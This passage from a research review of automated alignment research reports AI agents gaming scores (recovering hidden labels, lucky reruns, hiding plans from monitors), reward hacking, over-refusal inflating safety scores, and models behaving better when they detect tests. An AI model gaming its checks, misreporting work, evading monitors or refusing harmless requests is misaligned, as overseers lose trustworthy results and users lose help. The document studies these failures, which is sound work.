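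EM Posterior requires the strong model's judgments to be useful before training, and on this data they hardly were. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for the judgments in the wrong way, by having the model choose between A and B in a single word. Letting it reason first might have worked better. There is no evidence yet that the agents' methods work on large models, but one unsuccessful trial with a known weakness is not much evidence against them.

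### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues had tried to make the datasets hard to exploit. In the coding data, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the answer from how hard the problem looked. The agents still found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- They used accidental patterns in the data that gave away the right answers.
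- They trained with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They used the server's scores to recover some of the hidden labels.
- On the coding data, they tested the programs directly, so neither the teacher nor the student had any part in the answer.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified entries in which they detected cheating.

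They ran the main search on the chat data because it was the hardest of the three datasets to exploit. The maths and coding tests included questions that were harder than the training questions or came from other sources. But these questions had the same accidental patterns as the training questions, so they didn't expose the methods that relied on those patterns.

Even without deliberate cheating, an agent that can check its score as often as it likes will pick some methods partly because they scored well by luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect turned their test set into a validation set. Invented numbers give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If the gap is 20 points and each accuracy measurement has a standard error of one point, the PGR has a standard error of 0.05. The best of 100 equally good methods would then score about 2.5 standard errors,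 or about 0.13, too high on average. That error is substantial but much smaller than the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. The result of 0.94 on maths is also reassuring, because the agents developed that method on different data.

### The task as an RL environment

The experiments updated the weights of the small student but did not update those of Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the agents. The agents used the scores only to decide what to try next. The study shows that researchers can define a score for an alignment problem and that agents can search for solutions. It provides no evidence that RL on that score would produce a better alignment researcher.

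The task meets several conditions for an RL environment. A program computes the reward and gives credit for partial success, and the setting is easy to reset. Burns and colleagues point out that the setup works with any pair of weak and strong models and any task of interest. They used 22 language datasets, so a developer could probably make hundreds of versions.

The reward also separates good ideas from ordinary ones much more sharply than the one Si and colleagues used for pre-training, which was barely higher for the best known recipe than for the unchanged starting code. With PGR as the reward, matching the human baseline would give 0.23 and matching the agents' best method 0.97. Suppose again that a simple change runs 95% of the time and matches the baseline, while a complicated one runs 30% of the time and matches the best method. The average reward is 0.22 for the simple change and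 0.29 for the complicated one, so RL would favour the more ambitious idea.

The cost depends on what counts as a rollout. Each of the nine agents worked for about 89 hours. If a rollout were a whole session, one group of eight would cost about $16,000, and training needs many groups. A rollout could instead consist of one proposal and one experiment. A group of 128 would take at most 256 GPU-hours if each experiment needs a single GPU, which is well under what a batch uses in Si and colleagues' pre-training environment. But a model trained this way wouldn't learn to follow up its own results over several days, which was a large part of what the agents did. Wen and colleagues suggest using the long sessions more cheaply by training later agents on the records, including the failed experiments that researchers rarely publish.

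The most obvious weakness is that agents can hack the score. In a search, people can inspect the winning method and disqualify it if it cheats. RL would reinforce every trick that went undetected, and nobody could read thousands of rollouts closely enough to catch them all. The agents in this experiment already found these tricks without any training on the task.

A high PGR may also mean less for alignment than it appears to. Calculating it requires the true labels, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment imitates, where people supervise a model much more capable than they are. Developers would have to choose a method by testing it on problems with known answers, then trust it on problems without them.

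Burns and colleagues give two reasons why the known problems may be too easy. First, strong models are trained on text in which people do these tasks well, so they may already be able to produce the right answers easily. There would be no such examples for skills beyond human ability. Second, future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, and might learn to reproduce the rater's mistakes. Training has given today's models little incentive to learn how a much smaller model errs. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller students did. Several of the agents' methods rely on what the student already knows, so an unrealistically knowledgeable student would make them look better than they are.

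### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Designing evaluations here means choosing data, models and measurements that agents can work on for a long time without overfitting to them. Anthropic adds that running many experiments may partly make up for poor research taste, because an agent that tries enough ideas doesn't need to know in advance which are good. It also says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, partly in the hope that better methods for it would help with fuzzier problems.

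The project supports their conclusion. The researchers prepared three datasets with some care, and the agents exploited two of them so thoroughly that those two were of no use for the main search. As Bowkis and colleagues observe, people also devised the measure, PGR, and the agents only optimised it. People still have to judge whether a result holds outside the experiment and whether the agents have improved anything besides the score.

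Designing evaluations may be harder to automate than the rest of the work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) says it is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research. For the purposes of automation, he groups it with conceptual research, which Carlsmith expected people to have the most trouble judging. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) wants the field to build many more scored tasks, but thinks some questions will be hard to turn into such tasks. One is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is also the main question about any method with a high PGR.

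Agents can sometimes improve an evaluation, though. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research group Arcadia Impact, each with four to six Claude agents. In one, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that it would survive further training. Their first methods already got the highest possible score, so they built harder tests and used these to find better methods. A second team did much the same. The researchers considered this by far the most successful of the projects. They attribute this to the agents being free to pursue the project's purpose once they could no longer raise the score. But people had already specified what the agents should achieve, so making the test harder was a fairly well-defined task.

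Kirgis and colleagues removed the score altogether, so the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as good evidence. They gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the original authors had taken. But they judged evidence poorly. They rejected these ideas on the basis of small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

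## Experiments on alignment failures scored by public benchmarks

Many alignment failures already have public benchmarks, which measure, for example, how often a model lies under pressure, goes along with a user's mistake or helps with a harmful request. These scores can guide agents as PGR did for weak-to-strong supervision. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce ten of these failures.

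The ten failures are sycophancy (abandoning the truth to agree with a user), jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights and plenty of room to improve. Five agents then worked on the problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of the literature and sharing a forum and a leaderboard. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

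### One score from several benchmarks

The agents had three to five benchmarks to improve for each failure. On each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to a source document, the baseline was 0.577, so a trained model scoring 0.8 would close 53% of the gap to a perfect score of 1 (0.223/0.423).

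The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of their product for n benchmarks. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.6, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0, which is zero. A method that closes 0.6 of the gap on all three scores 0.6. An agent therefore can't make up for a neglected benchmark by doing very well on the others.

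This strictness would be a drawback in RL, because a method that helps on two benchmarks out of three would get the same zero reward as one that helps on none. If a typical proposal had an independent 70% chance of improving each of four benchmarks, only 24% of proposals would get any reward. When Chen and colleagues later scored ten failures together, they instead took the geometric mean over only the failures that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. Closing 0.9 of the gap on just one of the ten failures then scores 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, so RL could learn from partial successes.

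### Checks on the agents and their methods

The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment submitted predictions, and some used the returned scores to recover the hidden labels. In these experiments, the agents submitted a trained model, and a separate evaluator tested it on data they had no permission to read. They knew the names of the scored benchmarks but saw none of the questions. For each alignment failure, the evaluator also held out one benchmark whose identity the agents never learned.

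Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or text written by the agent or a larger model. Without the rule against model-written text, an agent could have written good answers itself and trained the small model to copy them. Another monitor rejected methods whose code didn't match the paper.

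The capability check disqualified methods that made the model worse at other things. It used 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 school arithmetic problems and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

With so few questions, a drop of about 11 points could still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it is hard to attribute all ten to chance. In the first version of the paper, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that the reported methods preserved general capability. They changed this to "largely preserves" in the revised version, which fits the scores better.

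### Gains beyond the scored benchmarks

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

The winning method for deception, for example, trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave when asked neutrally. Before training, the model could answer a factual question correctly, then give a false answer when the user offered a tip for saying something pleasing. Careless training of this kind might teach a model to contradict everything a user adds, so the agent built pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a false statement and the other a true one. It trained the model to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. The method closed 82% of the gap.

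For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the leading method with the best held-out score and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original. The gains held in these larger models.

They also tested the chosen methods with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. In a Petri audit, one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario meant to provoke bad behaviour and talks to the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. Models trained with the agents' methods scored better than the untrained model in almost all the audits, which lasted one, three or five turns. This is better evidence than the held-out result, because nobody had used Petri to choose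 the methods.

For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard:

| Method | Deception: Petri rating | Prompt injection: Petri rating |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the lowest-scoring methods and the median one. The top-scoring method for deception did no better than the median, and a method near the bottom made the model worse than no training, even though its benchmark score was above zero. Four methods per failure are too few to show whether the gains stop at the median or just slow down. If they stop, an agent that kept raising the score past that point would mostly be getting better at the benchmarks themselves.

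Using several benchmarks proved essential. When a team of agents optimised only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two other benchmarks from the original set, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising a different benchmark. All three teams improved their scores on their own benchmarks, but the average change on benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero. Many methods raised the score by making the model refuse more, so a separate check for excessive refusal was needed to catch them. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

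### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose training methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of searching to do so.

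The researchers never saw their scores, so they couldn't revise a failed proposal as the agents could. The geometric mean is especially hard on untested ideas because the total is zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison.

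Anthropic's headline figures make the difference between the agents and the human researchers look larger than it was. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%, but this compares the average of the agents' best results from several runs with the average of six human proposals. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal, and both centered on training the model to give its own honest answer under pressure.

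An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the GPUs. In that time they can produce about 150 ideas, along with their results. At $150 an hour, a researcher costs $1,200 for the eight hours spent on one untested idea.

But those 150 ideas tend to be very similar. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variant of a published technique. Chen and colleagues tried starting the five agents on five different human ideas for jailbreaks, but the extra variety disappeared after about 20 methods. They had more success with a judge that rejected unsurprising proposals. On power seeking, using the judge led to a method that was far safer under Petri than the original winner, but on sycophancy the resulting method was barely better than no training.

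### Cheating in 2.4% of attempts

After the runs, a monitor read all 1,601 trajectories, including the agents' reasoning, and Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some cases fit more than one description. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of an already good method.

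The true rate could be higher, because the monitor detects cheating mainly from what the agents write. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but doesn't assume that future models will do the same.

A cheating rate of 2.4% is easy to manage in a search but would be less reassuring at the start of an RL run. Training could make the cheating more common, as it did when AutoTriton learned to return PyTorch code. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward might help, but it could also teach agents to hide their intentions, as Baker and colleagues found.

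### A week on larger models

A fix for one failure may cause another. To look for this, Chen and colleagues gave twelve agents one week to improve a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of harm at once, and gave another twelve agents one week to do the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. The ten kinds overlap with the original list but also include self-harm, child safety and emotional reliance. Running several benchmarks for each kind of harm would have been too slow, so they used Petri to score each submission from 548 conversations.

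| Result | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Submissions that passed every check | 267 | 137 |
| Best score that passed (out of 100) | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Highest score rejected | 48.0 | 54.4 |
| Average Petri rating, untrained model | 6.20 | 6.54 |
| Average Petri rating, best passing model | 4.92 | 4.30 |

Reducing one harm rarely made another much worse, but safety did conflict with helpfulness. Of the 73 rejected submissions for the smaller model, 69 failed a check that limits refusals of harmless requests. The rejected submission that scored 48.0 beat the winner on nine of the ten harms. Both winners came close to failing the same check, so the search had used nearly all the extra refusal the check allowed. A reward that included Petri's harm ratings but no measure of helpfulness would probably produce a model that refuses far too much.

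Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model align a stronger one, which is closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 datasets, and the best one closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

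The winning dataset had about 2,400 examples. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But Sonnet 5 chose the winner using the same Petri audit that supplied the final score, whereas production training also has to address problems the audit doesn't measure, such as political bias. The early model had also already been trained on some alignment data. Still, it is striking that so little data brought it this close to the released model on ten failures.

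### What a training rollout would cost

As in the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents' own weights stayed fixed while they searched. But the setup could serve as a fairly cheap RL environment.

Training a small model here takes half a GPU-hour, compared with about 3.3 in the nanoGPT environment of Si and colleagues. A group of 128 proposals therefore takes 64 GPU-hours instead of 427. Running the safety benchmarks adds to this, but even if it doubled the GPU time, a rollout would still need less than a third as much as in the nanoGPT environment. These figures exclude the compute for the agents and for the AI judges that grade many of the answers. The compute needed for experiments is therefore no reason to expect RL to work less well for this kind of alignment research than for capabilities research.

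The advantage disappears on larger models. In the week-long runs, each of the twelve agents had eight GPUs, or about 16,000 GPU-hours per run in total. This was about 47 GPU-hours per scored submission on the 32-billion-weight model and 71 on the larger one. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem with failures that appear only when an agent works for days, since detecting them reliably may take many long runs. They think alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

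Rosu and Wang (2026) provide some direct evidence of what happens when RL optimizes a score from Petri. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, they trained the auditor, the model that questions the model under test. When they rewarded it with a Petri-derived measure of how concerning the tested model's behaviour looked, it learned to manufacture alarming findings. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit. The result may not carry over fully to an agent that only submits a trained model, because an auditor has more control over the score. But it shows that a Petri score can work well for judging and still fail as a reward.

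### Models that behave well only when tested

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they thought research on them was relatively safe to automate. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated research is dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors through, and respond that they scored results on benchmarks fixed in advance. In the first version of the paper, they contrasted "an objective benchmark" with "a fallible human", but they later dropped this wording. People still chose the benchmarks, and AI judges graded many of the answers. The agents, their monitors and Petri's auditor and judge were also all Claude models. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so if one misses a flaw, the others may miss it too.

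The benchmarks also can't cover failures too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last when a model goes through a lot of further RL on other tasks, as commercial models do.

The most serious problem is that a benchmark measures only what a model does during the benchmark. Suppose a model lies in half of all relevant situations. One training method reduces this to 20% everywhere, while another teaches the model to recognise tests, so that it lies 5% of the time in tests and 50% of the time elsewhere. On the benchmark, the first method closes 60% of the gap to zero lying and the second closes 90%. A search would therefore pick the second, and RL would make agents more likely to propose methods like it. A held-out benchmark wouldn't help if the model recognised it as a test too.

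This probably had little effect on the main results, since models with a few billion weights are unlikely to be good at detecting tests. For the larger models, Chen and colleagues had a judge check for signs that the model had detected the test. The untrained models scored almost exactly 1, the lowest rating. But the judge could see only the conversation, so a model that detected the test without showing it would also have scored low.

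Newer models do seem to notice when they are being benchmarked. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a coding environment that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

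Signals inside a model can reveal that it is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. Anthropic used these signals to examine audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic barely reported whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

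Models don't always look better in evaluations. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' choices in OpenAI's agent safety evaluations with similar choices in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose did make a difference, and correct and incorrect purposes shifted the results in opposite directions. This may explain why peralice's extra line, which also revealed what the benchmark measured, had such a large effect.

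A benchmark score can be too low or too high, depending on how the model interprets the test. OpenAI has started to track how model behavior differs between evaluations and real use. A developer could use the same comparison to vet a benchmark before using it as a reward, but only for failures that occur often enough in ordinary use to be counted.

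## Experiments with rewards for research that has no automatic score

Much research has no benchmark to use as a reward. No program can determine whether a research plan is sound or whether an audit of a model missed something. To build a reward for such work, developers can grade it against written criteria, ask the model to predict results they already have, plant a flaw and check whether the model finds it, or use AI to help the judge. Researchers have trained models with all four methods, though not always through RL.

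### Research plans graded by checklist

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained models to write research plans without carrying out any of the plans. A language model turned each of 6,872 accepted machine learning papers into a research goal and a rubric, a checklist of ten things that a good plan should include. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Its rubric required, among other things, that the method run without human help and determine when to stop revising.

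The model in training, which had 30 billion weights, saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan, and this copy also saw the rubric and a reference solution based on the paper. The extra information was meant to make grading easier than planning, so that a model could usefully grade its own improved version. For each item, the grader listed any of seven general guidelines that the plan broke, such as being specific or avoiding overlooked flaws. An item counted as satisfied only if this list was empty. The reward was

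reward = satisfied items / all items − penalty

where the penalty is 1 if the plan runs over 750 words or ignores the required format. A plan that satisfies seven of the ten items earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it is too long. Without a limit, plans had grown much longer in early trials, because a longer plan touches more items and AI judges tend to favour length.

Twenty-five experts then compared the original and trained models' plans for 100 goals, with three experts judging each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, although the average score rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

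| Criterion | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77% |
| Likely to produce better results | 73% |
| Investigates more thoroughly | 73% |
| Clearer to carry out | 44% |
| More feasible | 36% |

The low score for feasibility probably comes from the grader. Its marks for saving cost and effort rose during training, while those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, fell. After about 120 training steps, the two graders' overall marks also diverged. The later plans contained superfluous details that may have raised the weaker grader's marks, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. They could find that stopping point because a stronger grader existed. A company training the most capable model available would need human experts to find it.

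Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' judgments about which would produce better results are weak evidence. Si and colleagues had found that ideas often failed in practice even when they had convinced expert reviewers. A rubric also partly describes the solution that one paper happened to use. In the documentation example, one item requires trial and error modelled on how people learn to use tools. This is not part of the stated goal, so a plan that used a better idea instead would lose that point. Such items may be a minority, since the experts rated 84% of rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan.

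The method could serve capabilities or alignment research, depending on which papers it uses. Training on medical papers raised the scores of machine learning plans by 15%, so some of the skill carries over between fields. But rubrics drawn from alignment papers would contain whatever mistakes alignment researchers currently share.

### Predicting how an experiment turned out

Papers also record which method won, so a program can check a model's prediction of the winner. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model descriptions of two methods, such as two jailbreaks, and asked which had done better on most of a paper's benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and combined it with a system that searches older papers. The combined system chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without this training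 did no better than chance. On 45 harder pairs from natural language processing, it got 29 right, compared with 22 for the majority vote of five experts. The topics included alignment, so the skill could help with both capabilities and alignment research.

Wen and colleagues trained their model directly on the right answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used RL to train a model that also explained its choices. With RL alone, the model hacked the reward and left its reasoning unfinished. When they first had it imitate written explanations and then applied RL, it reached 71% accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter version that gave only the answer, without RL, reached 77%. Questions with two possible answers provide a poor signal about reasoning, because a model that guesses is right half the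 time, and RL then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess.

A good predictor can also supply the reward for another model, as in the Kaggle experiments of Yang, Sarwar and colleagues. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, applied this idea to the design of language models. Their predictor, GPT-6 Sol with fixed weights, used the records of 100 real experiments to estimate how much each new proposal would reduce a model's loss. The model in training, Qwen3.8-27B, received a higher reward for proposals with larger predicted gains, plus a bonus for proposals that differed from the rest of their group. Three times during training, Lin and colleagues ran some of the predictor's top-rated proposals and added the results to its records.

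They tested the trained model with real experiments on tasks it had not seen in training. For standard language models, its average proposal reduced the loss by 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.0065 for GPT-6 Sol's proposals. Before training, the model's average proposal had increased the loss. The gain from the best of every four proposals also rose, from 0.011 to 0.023. This is encouraging because the RL run by Si and colleagues had raised only the average, although four proposals are a much smaller sample than the batches of 128 or more in that run.

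Updating the records was essential. In a comparison run, the predictor kept only its first 100 records, and its accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, which is worse than chance. RL had reinforced proposals that the predictor mistakenly rated highly. For example, the predictor overrated a change to the optimizer that increased the loss, and in one family of training tasks the share of proposals containing this change rose from 30% to 79%. In the main run, the real results revealed the mistake and the share fell to 8%.

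Lin and colleagues calculated that running 25,600 proposals on a model with 486 million weights would cost over $16 million. Training their model with the predictor instead cost about $56,000, including 200 real runs that were cheaper on average than those in the estimate.

Other groups are collecting larger sets of results for predictors to learn from. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used records of more than 2,600 experiments, totaling over 171,000 GPU-hours. They found that giving a model more research knowledge could improve its rankings more than switching to another model or having it reason for longer. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models the first 20% of a training run. The strongest models correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed by a described code change, even though the early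 results did not separate them.

These projects are capabilities research, but alignment researchers could build a similar predictor of how a training method affects a model's score on a test of lying. The difficulty would be updating it. Lin and colleagues kept their predictor accurate by running the experiments whose results it predicted, but nobody can safely run an experiment to test whether a highly capable model will turn against its developers.

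### Flaws that somebody planted

Researchers can also create the right answer themselves by training a model to have a hidden flaw, then asking an agent to find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* explains that knowing the model's objective gives researchers clear criteria for judging an audit. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that uncovered such a hidden goal in 42% of attempts at a challenge first set for human teams. Planted flaws would also discourage the false alarms that Rosu and Wang's auditor learned to raise, because only naming the real flaw would earn a reward.

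Most work of this kind evaluates agents but doesn't train them. *AuditBench* (2026) has 56 models with 14 planted behaviours between them, such as deferring to users too much or opposing AI regulation. The models were also trained not to confess. An agent investigates each model and submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if any is right. This is a reasonable test for an agent that doesn't know the list of behaviours, but it would make a bad RL environment. If the 14 behaviours are equally common, an agent that learned the list could name the same ten every time and succeed on 71% of the models without investigating anything. A training environment would need to include hundreds of behaviours and allow fewer guesses.

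Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted behaviours in nearly 600 copies of an open model with 70 billion weights. One copy downplayed fire risks, for example, and another always chose the cheapest house. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works with any of the copies, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. In a second stage, an AI judge compared the adapter's reports with the planted behaviours, and training on pairs of reports favoured the more accurate one. This stage used the planted behaviours to update weights, but with a simpler method than RL.

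When the AuditBench agent could use the adapter, it succeeded with 59% of the models, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter had not been trained on models resembling those in AuditBench, so it had learned something fairly general. It did less well on a model trained to exploit a reward model's biases. Over 100 questions, it revealed 16 of that model's 52 behaviours, but never the underlying aim of getting a high reward. Most of the flaws planted in its training models were single habits, whereas the misalignment researchers fear most is a hidden aim that could produce many different behaviours.

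Researchers have also used planted flaws in RL. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes an OpenAI project in which people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them. The researchers then used RLHF to train a critic to point out flaws. The critic missed fewer planted bugs than before, but on real programs, the improvement in people's judgements was too small to distinguish from noise. Leike warned that natural-looking flaws are hard to plant. A critic may learn to spot mistakes that people make on purpose, which may differ from those that models make by accident. Code critics are useful in any AI research, while finding hidden objectives is mainly alignment research.

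### Descriptions that must reproduce an activation

In interpretability, there is sometimes a known answer that nobody has to plant. While a language model reads, its internal state at each word is a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers can record these numbers exactly, but they can't tell what they mean. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words, and a second model to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The first model's reward is

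r = −‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the second model's reconstruction. The reward increases as R(z) gets closer to h.

The two models first imitated text summaries, which let them account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations. RL raised this to 60–80%. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English, and the descriptions suggested that it was persistently treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Auditing agents with access to the descriptions were also better at finding the cause of a planted misalignment.

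The automatic reward in this alignment research measures whether the second model can use the descriptions, not whether they are true. The descriptions often include false details, such as the name of a king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The reward doesn't require readable language either, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the initial imitation, and a penalty for drifting away from it, to keep the descriptions readable. They advise looking for themes that recur across neighbouring words, and they confirmed their main findings by other methods. Checking whether the descriptions are true has no automatic score, so people still do it.

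### Debate as a reward

When nobody has the right answer, developers can try to improve the judge. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people supervise work that they couldn't judge well alone. Weaker models sometimes stand in for the people. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which is right. The hope is that a flaw is easier to recognise once an opponent has pointed it out.

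Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate as a reward for RL. They used mathematics problems with known answers, but used those answers only to measure the results, not in the debate training. One model played both "Alice", who solved a problem, and "Bob", who criticised the solution. A weaker model with fixed weights judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25. Training updated the model in both roles.

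Without Bob, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The peak without Bob was 72.6%, and a model rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between them. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points of accuracy, and for research tasks they are probably right. Without known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

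Debate also introduced a new way to hack the reward. In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevents Bob from making a complicated but correct objection. They think models trained through debate will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers add restrictions like this one. An even weaker judge was easier to fool, though an extra round of debate compensated for that.

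The experiment trained a model to do mathematics rather than research. Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research among the tasks debate is meant for, and the method would work equally well for capabilities and alignment research if the judge could follow the arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Reading one side's case and questioning that side didn't help. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, and most of the weaker models gained little.

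An accuracy of 57.6% would make a poor reward. If the judges accept 42.4% of wrong answers and reject 42.4% of right ones, the learning signal is 1 − 0.424 − 0.424, or about 15% of its full strength, according to the formula in Gupta and Joshi's survey. Groups of judges whose votes were weighted differently reached 65.3% accuracy, which would double the signal to about 31%. But the formula assumes random mistakes, and training would teach models to exploit consistent ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training with an imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. Carro and colleagues did no training, so their debaters had no chance to learn this.

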